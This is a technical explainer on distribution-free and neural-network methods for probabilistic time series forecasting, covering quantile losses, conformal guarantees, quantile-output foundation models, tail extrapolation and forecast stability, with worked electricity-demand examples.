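# Distribution-free and neural-network methods for probabilistic time series forecasting, and how they are validated

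## Probabilistic forecasts and what "distribution-free" means

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible future values of a quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. A grid operator who is told only that electricity demand at noon tomorrow will be about 50 gigawatts (GW) cannot work out how much spare capacity to keep running, because that depends on how likely demand is to reach 60 GW. Hospital planners have the same problem with case counts, and so do flood forecasters and risk managers at banks. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives examples like these as the main reason for forecasting a whole distribution.

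Neural networks now produce many of these forecasts, and their developers often call them "distribution-free". The term has two quite different meanings, which take a few definitions to tell apart.

### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, such as hourly national electricity demand. The forecasting origin is the time when a forecast is made, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the target. In hourly data, a forecast made at noon today for noon tomorrow has a horizon of 24. A forecast window consists of the past values the model uses for one forecast (say, three weeks of hourly demand) and the future values it must predict (say, the next 24 hours).

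For each of those future hours, the forecaster issues a predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution of the outcome given what is known at the origin. It can be written as a distribution function, a density or a quantile function. Let Y be demand at noon tomorrow. The distribution function F(y) is the probability that Y is at or below y, so it rises from 0 to 1 as y grows. The density f(y) is the slope of F, and the area under it between two values is the probability that Y falls between them. The quantile function is the inverse of F. It takes a probability level τ and returns the value that Y should fall at or below with probability τ.

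Suppose the forecast for noon tomorrow has a 10% quantile of 42 GW, a 50% quantile (the median) of 50 GW and a 90% quantile of 61 GW. The forecast gives demand a 10% chance of falling below 42 GW and a 10% chance of exceeding 61 GW, so the range from 42 to 61 GW is an 80% prediction interval. If such forecasts are well calibrated, about 80 in every 100 of these intervals will contain the actual demand. The three quantiles do not determine the density, because many different densities have these same quantiles, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

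### What a bell curve gets wrong

The traditional shortcut is to assume that the predictive distribution is Gaussian, a bell curve fully described by its mean and standard deviation. In the crudest version, the forecaster takes a point forecast and adds and subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of past errors. With a multiple of 1.5, the intervals would have about 86% coverage if the errors were Gaussian with constant spread. Besher and colleagues note that real errors often violate both assumptions, and that intervals several steps ahead can be badly off as a result, as happened in epidemic forecasting.

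A Gaussian centred at 50 GW cannot match both the 10% quantile of the demand forecast, 42 GW, and the 90% quantile, 61 GW, because a Gaussian is symmetric. Its 10% and 90% quantiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, so matching the lower quantile requires a standard deviation of 6.2 GW, while matching the upper one requires 8.6 GW. With 6.2 GW, the Gaussian gives demand above 61 GW a probability of about 4% instead of 10%, and an operator who relies on it will hold too little in reserve. With 8.6 GW, it gives demand below 42 GW a probability of about 18% instead of 10%.

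A Gaussian can fit even worse when the distribution has two peaks than when it is skewed like this. For example, a cold front might have a 50% chance of arriving before noon, with demand near 58 GW if it does and near 44 GW if it doesn't, give or take 2 GW in both cases. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks at 51 GW and assigns a 22% probability to demand between 49 and 53 GW, when the true probability is 0.6%.

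A Gaussian also fits poorly when a series is mostly zero. Suppose a warehouse sells no units of a spare part on 80% of days and five units on the other 20%. A Gaussian with the same mean (1) and standard deviation (2) gives a 31% probability to negative sales. Its 90% quantile is about 3.6 units, when the correct value is 5. Series like this are common in industry. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a reason to want methods that need no explicit distributional assumption, with the sales data of the M5 forecasting competition as an example.

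For decades, forecasters have chosen distribution families that suit their data better than the Gaussian. For rainfall, meteorologists have combined a probability of exactly zero rain with a skewed gamma distribution for the wet days. Wind power cannot fall below zero or exceed the turbines' capacity, and a beta distribution keeps forecasts within both limits. Choosing a family works well when somebody understands the series, but less well for a model that must forecast thousands of unrelated series. Van Belle and colleagues observe that in practice the choice often rests on mathematical convenience.

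### How a network learns to forecast, and how to test it

A forecasting network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the past values of a window and outputs a description of the predictive distribution for each future step. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a penalty that compares a forecast with what happened. The choice of loss determines what the network learns to predict. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) gives the standard example of a model that learns the median by minimising average absolute error. The pinball loss, a version of this penalty that penalises over- and under-prediction unequally, can make the model learn any other quantile.

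Van Belle and colleagues use a typical training procedure. They draw a series at random from a large collection, then pick a random origin within it. The network takes the values up to the origin as input and outputs a distribution for each following period. They score these distributions against the actual values and divide the score by the average step-to-step change in the recent past, so that a series in the tens of thousands doesn't outweigh one in single digits. Then they adjust the weights to lower the score and repeat with new draws. Forecasters call such a model "global" because it uses one set of weights for every series.

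A time series foundation model takes this further. The network is pretrained on a large and mixed collection of series, then forecasts a new series from its history without further fitting (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). This last step is called zero-shot forecasting.

Forecasting models must be tested on data that come after their training data. If an analyst assigned hours to the training and test sets at random, the network could train on Wednesday's demand, which reveals much about Tuesday's, and then be tested on Tuesday's. Rolling-origin evaluation avoids this. For example, the analyst trains the model on data up to the end of 2025 and issues a forecast at midnight on 1 January for the next 24 hours. After comparing the forecast with actual demand, the analyst moves the origin forward one day, adds the new data to the model's history, and forecasts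 again. By the end of March there are 90 forecasts for noon. If their 10% quantiles are right, demand should have fallen below them on about nine of those days, though the exact count will vary by chance. If the model is a foundation model, its pretraining data must also exclude the test period.

Forecasters can choose whether to refit the weights each time the origin moves. Van Belle and colleagues cite work on the M5 data in which updating a tree-based model less often reduced computation without reducing accuracy.

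When windows overlap, the test also produces several forecasts of the same hour from different origins, and an average score can hide how the forecast changes from one origin to the next. In a simulation, the same team built two forecasters of a shop's demand with practically identical scores at every horizon. One revised its forecasts smoothly towards the true value, while the other swung from one side of it to the other. When the horizon shortened from three steps to two, the erratic forecaster's revisions were three times as large as the steady one's. A simulated shopkeeper who ordered stock at every forecast update earned about 1% to 3.5% more with the steady forecaster.

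### Where these methods came from

The oldest formal approach is Bayesian. The statistician puts a probability distribution on a model's unknown parameters, updates it with data, and averages the model's predictions over the remaining uncertainty. Tyralis and Papacharalampous trace this approach to work in the 1960s. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the minimisation problem that yields a sample's quantiles to linear models, so that a quantile could depend on other variables. In 1994, Nix and Weigend had a neural network output a mean and a variance, and Bishop had one output the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. Taylor combined neural networks with quantile regression in *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (2000). He used the method to estimate the distribution of exchange-rate returns over several days and found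 it a useful alternative to quantiles from GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility. Over the next two decades, researchers built larger models and began training them on many series at once. A recent example is Mistral's family of foundation models. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) report in *Timestral* that the largest has 209 million weights, outputs 21 quantiles for each future step, and ranks first on three public benchmarks.

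### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Van Belle and colleagues use "distribution-free" to describe their network's output, a predictive distribution whose shape does not have to belong to a parametric family (a set of curves, such as the Gaussians, in which a few numbers specify each curve). The network represents the quantile function as a chain of straight segments that never slopes downwards and can take a great variety of shapes. This flexibility does not guarantee that the shape will be right. For example, a badly trained network of this kind can issue 80% intervals that contain the outcome only half the time.

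In its other sense, "distribution-free" describes a guarantee. Conformal prediction sets the width of intervals from the ranks of past forecast errors. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it guarantees average coverage for independent draws from any distribution, at any sample size and with any underlying model. If the model is poor, the intervals will be wide. The guarantee holds even when the underlying forecast assumes a Gaussian distribution.

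The literature uses "distribution-free" both for methods that assume no parametric family and for methods with a finite-sample coverage guarantee. Besher and colleagues' survey classes conformal prediction, which has such a guarantee, as "distribution-free calibration", but also applies "distribution-free" to networks that learn intervals by trading width against coverage during training, which have no such guarantee. Their comparison of methods is more careful, listing parametric assumptions and coverage guarantees in separate columns. Ensembles of randomised networks, for example, need no parametric family but have no coverage guarantee.

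Under either meaning, distribution-free methods still make assumptions. The conformal theorem needs exchangeability, which means that shuffling the observations would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls exchangeability "still a strong assumption", because it rules out many shifts over time that are routine in practice. Hourly electricity demand, for example, is not exchangeable, because shuffling a year of it would scatter January evenings among July nights and destroy the seasonal pattern. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists drift and correlation over time among the ways the condition fails, and adds that standard versions of the method also need a fitting procedure that treats all data points alike. Many forecasters sensibly give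 recent weeks more weight, which violates this requirement.

A distribution-free method still makes assumptions about other parts of the model, such as how the forecast depends on the inputs. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) compares its network with two older methods. One is linear quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution but requires each quantile to be a linear function of the inputs. The other is a network that outputs a mean and a variance. It can fit any curve in the inputs, but it assumes the distribution is Gaussian.

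For models that train across many series, the larger assumption is probably the choice of training data. Petralia and colleagues describe such a model as an approximate Bayesian forecaster whose prior is its training data. The network infers from a new series' history which of the processes in its training data could have produced it, and forecasts accordingly. If the training data contain too much unpredictable variation, forecasts are too wide even for regular series. If they contain too little, the model is overconfident. The choice of training data therefore affects every interval, even though this account involves no parametric family.

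### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a Gaussian and to a conformal interval around it. Real systems are often less tidy.

A network can output a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian and an extra parameter that sets how heavy they are, so it accommodates occasional extreme values better. It is still one parametric family, and it is symmetric. If its median is 50 GW and its 10% quantile is 42 GW, its 90% quantile must be 58 GW, whatever the value of the extra parameter. It therefore cannot represent the demand forecast of 42, 50 and 61 GW.

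A mixture of many Gaussians is harder to classify. The network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, and the forecast is their weighted sum. *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks* (2019) studies Bishop's version for financial data. Two components are enough for the cold-front day. Besher and colleagues list the method under parametric distributions, while Van Belle and colleagues mention learned mixtures among the ways to escape the limits of a predefined distribution. Both have a point, because the method's flexibility depends on the number of components. With three, the forecast depends on eight numbers and belongs to a parametric family, though a flexible one. With a hundred, it can imitate nearly any shape in the body of the distribution, but its far tails still decay as fast as a Gaussian's, which limits its use for forecasting extremes.

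The number of parameters does not determine whether a forecast is distribution-free. *Deep Distribution Regression* (Li, Bondell and Reich, 2019) divides the range of outcomes into bins, uses a network to estimate the probability of each bin, and treats the density as constant within it. With 3,000 bins between 20 and 80 GW, each bin is 20 megawatts wide and the forecast has 2,999 free numbers, ten times as many as the hundred-part mixture. Yet this histogram has a better claim to be called distribution-free, because it can represent any shape on that range except for detail finer than a bin. It still relies on assumptions, such as that demand never exceeds 80 GW. The results also depend on where the bins are cut, and using more bins leaves fewer observations in each. Li and colleagues prove that the estimated density approaches the true one as data accumulate, but only if the true density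 is smooth and the estimates of the bin probabilities improve fast enough. They know of no result showing that deep networks meet the second condition.

So the output sense comes in degrees, and the useful thing to ask of a forecaster is which shapes it cannot produce.

A forecast can be distribution-free in the middle of the distribution and parametric in the tails. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) describes a foundation model that outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and assumes no shape between them. It gives no quantiles outside that range, but a grid operator who plans for the worst hour in a hundred needs the 99% quantile. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu describe the same gap in macroeconomics, where quantile regressions define the density only at the chosen quantiles and forecasters need a second step to get a full curve. That step reintroduces a parametric family. Extending the demand forecast upwards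 with a Gaussian tail through 50 and 61 GW gives a 99% quantile of 70 GW, while an exponential tail through the same two points gives almost 77 GW. The difference comes from the choice of tail, not from the data. An 80% interval from such a forecast does not depend on the assumed curve, but a 98% interval depends on it almost entirely. A finer grid, such as Timestral's 21 levels from 1% to 99%, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

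The last case is a Gaussian forecast with a conformal step on top. A mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 6.2 GW give an 80% interval from 42 to 58 GW. If such intervals missed too often on past days, and the ranks of the past errors imply adding 3 GW at each end, the new interval runs from 39 to 61 GW. If the days are exchangeable, intervals built this way contain the outcome at least 80% of the time on average, for any distribution of the data. This guarantee is distribution-free, but the output still isn't, and because the interval remains symmetric, most of its misses may fall on the high side, where they do the operator the most harm. The guarantee also doesn't cover other numbers read off the Gaussian curve, such as the chance of demand above 65 GW.

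The nine-quantile network, by contrast, leaves the shape of the distribution free, at least in the middle, but has no guarantee. Conformalized quantile regression offers both. It starts from a network's lower and upper quantiles and shifts them by an amount learned from held-out errors, which keeps the lopsided interval and adds the guarantee. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, which is doubtful for hourly demand.

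## Networks that output quantiles

The most direct way to forecast a distribution without assuming its shape is to have the network output several of its quantiles, as most current foundation models for time series do. Training requires a loss function, such as the pinball loss, whose expected value is smallest when the output equals the quantile at the chosen level.

### The pinball loss

For a level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the pinball loss is

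- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it.

Suppose a demand forecast for noon tomorrow has a 90% quantile of 61 GW. If demand is 57 GW, the forecast quantile is 4 GW above it and the quantile loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If demand is 70 GW, the forecast quantile is 9 GW below it and the loss is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each gigawatt of under-prediction adds nine times as much to the loss as a gigawatt of over-prediction, so minimizing the loss pushes the forecast up until outcomes rarely exceed it.

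The derivative of the expected loss shows exactly where it stops. Let Y be the uncertain outcome and F its distribution function, and write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected loss of a forecast q is

τ · E[(Y − q)⁺] + (1 − τ) · E[(q − Y)⁺].

Raising q slightly shortens every miss above the forecast, and such misses have probability 1 − F(q). It also lengthens every miss below the forecast, which has probability F(q). The derivative is therefore

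−τ · (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) · F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative of the expected loss, F(q) − τ, equals zero when F(q) = τ. This point is a minimum because F never decreases as q rises, so the best forecast is the τ-quantile. If a forecaster issued the median of 50 GW as the 90% quantile, the derivative would be 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and each additional gigawatt would at first reduce the expected loss by 0.4. The reduction falls to zero at 61 GW, the true 90% quantile.

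This argument assumes nothing about the shape of F, so it also holds when F has jumps. The spare part from the warehouse example sells no units on 80% of days and five units on the other 20%. At τ = 0.9, a forecast q between 0 and 5 has an expected loss of 0.08q + 0.18(5 − q), which falls until q = 5, the correct quantile. At τ = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 for every forecast from 0 to 5, so training does not favor any of them.

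A network's output depends on its inputs, so minimising the average loss over many windows pushes the output towards the quantile given those inputs. The output reaches that quantile only if the network is flexible enough and has enough training data.

The asymmetry of the pinball loss also matches real costs. A shopkeeper who buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10 loses 8 on each missed sale and 2 on each unsold item. These losses are ten times the pinball loss at τ = 0.8, so the most profitable stock level is the 80% quantile of demand. Van Belle and colleagues simulated a shopkeeper who followed this rule.

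### MQ-RNN

In 2017, most neural forecasters predicted one step ahead, then fed that prediction back in as an observation to predict the next step. Errors accumulate this way because the network trains on real values but forecasts from its own estimates. In *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017), Wen, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon proposed MQ-RNN, a network that outputs all the quantiles for all future steps at once.

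Suppose a network with an encoder and two decoders must forecast hourly demand for the next 24 hours at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. The encoder reads the past series hour by hour and updates a vector that summarises the history. A "global" decoder combines this summary with everything already known about the next day, such as holidays, and outputs one vector for each of the 24 hours plus one that all the hours share. For each hour, a "local" decoder takes that hour's vector, the shared vector and the known inputs for that hour, and outputs three quantiles. It uses the same weights for every hour. The training loss is the sum of the pinball losses for all 72 quantiles. Because the local decoder has the known inputs for each hour, it can forecast a sharp spike during a planned event, such as a sales promotion.

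The training scheme has outlasted the architecture. Wen and colleagues attached a copy of the decoder to every time step, so one pass over a year of hourly data trains the network on forecasts from thousands of origins. The usual practice had been to cut each series at a few random origins and treat each cut as a separate example. Near the end of the series, where some of the 24 targets don't exist yet, they dropped the missing terms from the loss. They called the scheme "forking-sequences" and found that it made training much more stable and forecasts more accurate. Amazon researchers still work on it. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to train multi-horizon forecasters with less computation and make their forecasts less volatile.

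### Quantile outputs in current foundation models

Foundation models replaced the recurrent encoder with larger networks, mostly transformers, but the output has changed little. *Timestral* is the newest example. It rescales the series by its running mean and standard deviation, compresses extreme values with an inverse hyperbolic sine, and cuts the result into patches of 32 steps. A transformer turns the patches into vectors, each of which depends only on its own patch and earlier ones. For each future patch, the model adds a placeholder, which draws on the vectors of the history. A final layer converts the placeholder's vector into 21 quantiles for each of the 32 steps, or 672 numbers, and the model then reverses the rescaling. Because the rescaling preserves order, reversing it maps the 90% quantile of the rescaled series to the 90% quantile of the original, but doesn't generally map the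 mean to the mean.

Like MQ-RNN, Timestral learns from many origins in one pass, whereas each training example for Amazon's Chronos-2 has a single history length and a single horizon. Several other models, including Google's TimesFM-3, also learn from many origins at once, but they train for longer horizons by blanking out stretches of the training series and forecasting across the gap. The blanked values are then missing from the history of every later forecast in that series. Timestral avoids this loss by keeping separate placeholders and observed values for the same patch, but this roughly doubles the number of vectors to process in training.

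The models differ more in which levels they output. Chronos-2 and Timestral each have 21. TiRex has nine, and t0-alpha, the model that *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) analyses most closely, has five: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The model in *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) also has nine, from 10% to 90%, and its point forecast is the median, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes. For the spare part, that forecast should therefore be zero every day, even though the warehouse sells one unit a day on average. Meyer and colleagues see the field converging on fixed quantiles, because they are simpler and need less computation than drawing samples. For example, Toto drew samples from a parametric distribution, while its successor Toto-2 outputs quantiles.

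TimesFM-3 led Meyer and colleagues' comparisons on three public benchmarks in September 2026, and Timestral overtook it in October. *TiRex-2* (2026) describes the successor to TiRex, which wins about half of its head-to-head comparisons with Chronos-2 on fev-bench, one of those benchmarks. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the output layer, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

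Timestral and t0-alpha both forecast up to 1,024 steps in one pass, which is about six weeks of hourly data, and feed their forecasts back in as inputs to go further. Timestral treats its medians as observations, which discards the uncertainty about the first 1,024 steps. t0-alpha makes five copies of the history, extends each with the forecasts at one of its five quantile levels, and pools the results. This carries some uncertainty forward, although hourly demand that stays at its 90% quantile for six weeks isn't a realistic path either.

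### Quantile crossing

The pinball loss scores each quantile level separately, so a network with a separate output for each level can predict a lower value for a higher quantile. Forecasters call this quantile crossing. Suppose a model has learned from winter data that, at a noon temperature of t degrees Celsius, the 80% quantile of demand is 57 − 0.5t GW and the 90% quantile is 61 − 0.9t GW. At 0 degrees the quantiles are 57 and 61 GW, and at 10 degrees both are 52 GW. On an unusually warm day of 15 degrees, the 80% quantile is 49.5 GW and the 90% quantile is 47.5 GW. Demand would then have an 80% chance of being below 49.5 GW and a 90% chance of being below 47.5 GW, so the probability of it falling between the two would be −10%. Crossing is most likely when levels are close together and inputs are unusual. Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile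 Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, point out that MQ-RNN and similar models can all produce crossed quantiles.

The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs, so that the 80% quantile becomes 47.5 GW and the 90% quantile 49.5 GW. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss. Here it lowers the total by 0.2, the 2 GW gap times the difference of 0.1 between the levels, whatever demand turns out to be. With an outcome of 60 GW, for example, the total falls from 19.65 to 19.45. But sorting doesn't correct the model's error in how demand depends on temperature.

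The output layer can also prevent crossing. The t0 model outputs its lowest quantile directly and obtains each higher one by adding an increment. It passes the raw number u for each increment through the function log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive. For the demand forecast, it could output 42 GW and then increments of 8 and 11 GW, which give quantiles of 50 and 61 GW. Timestral starts from the median and works outwards in both directions. In both models, the quantiles are in order whatever the inputs. A small drawback is that strictly positive increments can never give two levels the same value, so a forecast for the spare part, whose quantiles are all zero up to the 80% level, can only approximate those zeros. Park and colleagues also allow functions that can reach zero.

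### One function for all levels

A network with 21 outputs still has nothing to say about the 93% quantile. Several methods make it output the whole quantile function instead.

SQF-RNN, which Gasthaus and colleagues introduced in 2019, represents the quantile function as a chain of straight segments. The network outputs a starting value γ and a slope β for each segment, and the quantile at level α is

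q(α) = γ + Σ (βₗ − βₗ₋₁)(α − dₗ)⁺,

where dₗ is the level at which segment l begins and β₀ is 0. Each term changes the slope at one of these joints, or "knots". Suppose the knots are at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the starting value is 36 GW, and the slopes are 60, 20, 27.5 and 90 GW per unit of probability. The function then passes through 42 GW at 10%, 50 GW at 50% and 61 GW at 90%, as in the demand forecast. Its 70% quantile is 50 + 0.2 × 27.5 = 55.5 GW. As long as no slope is negative, quantiles cannot cross. Training minimises the CRPS, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. A chain of this kind does have a fixed end, though. In this example it reaches 70 GW at 100%, so the forecast gives demand above 70 GW no chance at all.

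SQF-RNN also learns where to put the knots. Park and colleagues argue that this much freedom makes training inefficient and hurts accuracy, especially in the tails. Their incremental quantile functions fix the knots in advance, compute the quantiles there by adding non-negative increments, join them with straight lines, and attach a parametric tail at each end. In a more flexible version, the network also learns the shape of the curve between knots. They use both versions as outputs for MQ-CNN, a convolutional relative of MQ-RNN, and report fewer inconsistencies and better accuracy than with its ordinary quantile outputs, a Gaussian output or SQF.

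An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an input. In training, each example is paired with a random τ between 0 and 1, and the network's single output is scored with the pinball loss at that level. Over many draws, this averages the loss over all levels, as the CRPS does. A user can then get the 37% quantile by entering 0.37, or draw samples by entering random levels. Gouttes and colleagues applied the idea to time series in 2021. The quantiles can still cross unless the network's design forces its output to rise with τ. The far tail is also hard to learn, because only about one draw in a hundred lies above 0.99.

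### Between and beyond the fixed levels

Quantiles between the fixed levels are usually estimated by linear interpolation. This works well on average, and across a large benchmark t0-alpha's interpolated levels were about as well calibrated as the ones it was trained on. It works less well when the distribution has a gap in the middle. On the cold-front day, demand has only a 0.6% chance of falling between 49 and 53 GW, but interpolating between the correct quantiles at t0-alpha's five levels gives that range a probability of 14%. Nine levels give 7.5%, and Timestral's 21 give 4.5%. All of these improve on the Gaussian's 22% but are still well above 0.6%. The median is also hard to learn on such a day, because any value from about 48 to 54 GW has nearly the same expected loss.

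Outside the outermost levels, the rule matters more. The software for TiRex and t0-alpha simply repeats the nearest quantile, so a user who requests the 99% quantile gets the 90% quantile. Park and colleagues use an exponential tail, in which every tenfold cut in the probability of exceeding a value adds the same number of gigawatts. If the last two known levels are a and b, with quantiles q(a) and q(b), then for any higher level α

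q(α) = q(b) + s · ln((1 − b)/(1 − α)), where s = (q(b) − q(a)) / ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For the demand forecast, s is 6.8 GW, which gives the 99% quantile of almost 77 GW from the previous section and a 99.9% quantile of 92 GW. These values depend heavily on the gap between the quantiles at the last two levels. If those levels are 80% and 90%, widening the gap by 1 GW while holding the 90% quantile fixed raises the 99% quantile by 3.3 GW.

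Park and colleagues also suggest the generalized Pareto distribution, which has an extra parameter that controls how heavy the tail is. With that parameter at 0.2 and the same density at 61 GW, the 99% quantile is 81 GW and the 99.9% quantile is 113 GW. We cannot tell from the quantiles up to 90% whether the 99.9% quantile should be 92 GW or 113 GW.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, regard extrapolation from deciles to the 1% or 99% level as unreliable without retraining. Meyer and colleagues tested such extrapolation on the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. With t0-alpha's ordinary software, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the 1% quantile. With exponential tails through the two outermost levels on each side, and no retraining, 1.6% did, and the pinball loss at the 1% and 99% levels fell by roughly half. On a subset of 12 tasks, the coverage of these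 tails was about as accurate as that of Chronos-2, which learns the 1% and 99% levels in training.

That is better than Perez-Diaz and colleagues' warning implies, and it makes repeating the last quantile hard to defend. But the coverage figures are averages over many series, so they could be the same if the tails were too short for electricity prices and too long for road traffic. The test also did not include quantiles as extreme as the one an operator needs to plan for the worst hour in a thousand.

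*Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*, by Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that computes product forecasts at fixed quantile levels. When a user requests any other level, the system estimates it using linear interpolation and exponential tails.

### Forecasts that change less between updates

An explicit quantile function also makes it easy to measure how much a forecast changes between updates. Suppose Monday's forecast for Thursday noon has 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of 42, 50 and 61 GW, and Tuesday's forecast for the same hour has 44, 51 and 60 GW. The absolute gaps are 2, 1 and 1 GW, or 1.33 GW on average. The average absolute gap over all quantile levels is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. StableSQF, which Van Belle and colleagues published in May 2026, adds this distance to the training loss.

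The network outputs a starting value and 30 slopes for each future period, with fixed knots that are denser near the ends, where quantile functions usually bend most. In training, it issues two sets of forecasts for each example, one from the chosen origin and one from a period earlier. The loss is

(1 − λ) × (average CRPS of both sets) + λ × (average Wasserstein distance where they overlap),

with both parts rescaled so that large series don't dominate. At λ = 0 the model, which they call SQF, aims only for accuracy. Larger values of λ make it trade accuracy for stability. An implicit quantile network would need sampling to estimate the same distance.

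The tests used 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, forecast up to six months ahead, and daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the M5 competition, forecast up to 14 days ahead. The table shows, relative to SQF, how much the average distance between successive forecasts fell for a given loss of accuracy.

| Increase in CRPS | Change in instability, M4 | Change in instability, M5 |
|---|---|---|
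| 0.5% | −26.1% | −60.4% |
| 1% | −29.9% | −65.0% |
| 2.5% | −44.5% | −78.3% |
| 5% | −56.6% | −86.0% |
| 10% | −68.9% | −91.5% |

Gains come easily at first and then get progressively harder. SQF was also more accurate than exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, whose CRPS was about 7% higher on M4 and 5% higher on M5.

Averaging each new SQF forecast with the previous stabilised one is much simpler than StableSQF and works nearly as well. It cut instability by 23% on M4 and 60% on M5 for the same 1% increase in CRPS, and on M5 it did slightly better than StableSQF at a 2.5% increase. Never updating a forecast removes the instability entirely, but it raised the CRPS by 29% on M4. On M5 the increase was only 4.3%, so most of the sales forecasts gained little from newer data.

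Averaging can't be focused on one part of the distribution. Van Belle and colleagues also trained versions in which the Wasserstein distance gave more weight to the tails. On M4, at a 1% increase in CRPS, the movement of the tails fell by 50.5%, against 39.9% with equal weights. A retailer who sets stock by a high quantile might want steadier tails, though the tail forecasts became less accurate. The results come from a single training run per setting and don't include coverage, so they don't show whether the steadier intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

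### Why daily quantiles do not add up to weekly ones

All the methods described so far forecast each future step separately, so they don't show whether a high value on Monday makes a high value on Tuesday more likely. *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (2019), a successor to MQ-RNN, lists this gap first among the pieces missing from the framework.

Dependence between days matters when someone needs a total. Suppose the forecast for each day of next week is a Gaussian with a median of 1,200 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and a 90% quantile of 1,264 GWh, which implies a standard deviation of 50 GWh. A planner who needs the 90% quantile of the week's total might add the seven daily quantiles and get about 8,850 GWh. If the days vary independently, high days and low days partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √7 = 132 GWh and its 90% quantile is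 8,570 GWh. The total would then exceed 8,850 GWh in about one week in 3,000, instead of the intended one in ten. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.8 and fades with distance (0.64 two days apart, and so on), the 90% quantile is 8,760 GWh. The sum of the daily quantiles is correct if all seven days are perfectly correlated. The daily forecasts are identical in all three cases, so the planner can't work out from them alone which total is right.

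The sum of daily quantiles can also be too low. The 70% quantile of the spare part's daily sales is zero, so seven of them add up to zero. If days are independent, however, the chance of selling nothing all week is only 21%, and the 70% quantile of weekly sales is ten units. At the 90% level the sum is too high, because the daily quantiles add up to 35 units while the weekly quantile is 15. Unlike means, which add up whatever the dependence between days, quantiles generally can't be summed this way.

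Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that infinitely many joint distributions share the same forecasts for each step but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path. This affects totals, the chance of crossing a threshold at some point during the day, and the chance that all of a day's intervals contain the demand. For 24 hourly intervals that each have correct 80% coverage, that chance is 80% if the hours move in perfect step and 0.5% if they are independent.

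One solution is to train the network to forecast the total directly, using the total's pinball loss. Quenneville-Bélair and colleagues' system does something similar, separately forecasting whole spans of time. This works when the planner knows in advance which totals will be needed. However, the forecasts may be inconsistent. For example, a network could centre its weekly forecast on 8,200 GWh while the means of its daily forecasts add up to 8,400 GWh. The alternative is to model the dependence between days, either by adding a copula (a joint distribution for the quantile levels that successive days reach) or by generating whole paths. A copula leaves the daily quantiles unchanged but reintroduces an assumption about shape, in this case the shape of the dependence between days.

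## Networks that output densities, bins or simulated paths

A network can output a complete density for each step, or simulate possible futures, rather than output a few quantiles. Users can then count how often an event of interest occurs in the simulated futures. Most networks that output a density learn by maximising the log-likelihood.

### Training by log-likelihood

If a forecast has density f and the outcome is y, the loss is −log f(y), with natural logarithms. It is low when the forecast put a lot of density where the outcome fell. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

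log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + 0.92.

If the forecast has a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 6.2 GW, the loss is 2.7 when demand is 50 GW and 10.9 when it is 75 GW. Raising the standard deviation to 8.6 GW changes these losses to 3.1 and 7.3. A wider forecast increases the loss slightly on ordinary days and reduces it a lot on extreme ones, so training produces a spread that reflects how large the errors usually are.

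No forecast density f has a lower expected loss than the true density g. The expected loss of f exceeds that of g by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ g log(g/f). Since log x ≤ x − 1, the negative of this divergence, ∫ g log(f/g), is at most ∫ (f − g), which is zero because both densities integrate to 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when f and g agree.

If the network can only output Gaussians, training finds the Gaussian with the smallest excess loss, which has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. On the cold-front day, when demand will be near either 44 or 58 GW, that Gaussian peaks at 51 GW, and training on more data would not fix this.

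Large misses also affect the log-likelihood and the pinball loss differently. The slope of the Gaussian loss in μ is (μ − y)/σ², so for a given σ, a miss of 25 GW produces a slope 25 times as steep as a miss of 1 GW. The slope of the pinball loss is −τ or 1 − τ, however large the miss. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes switching Datadog's Toto model from the log-likelihood to the pinball loss and changing the training algorithm as well, because the slope of the new loss shows which way to move an output but not how far.

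### From one family to many

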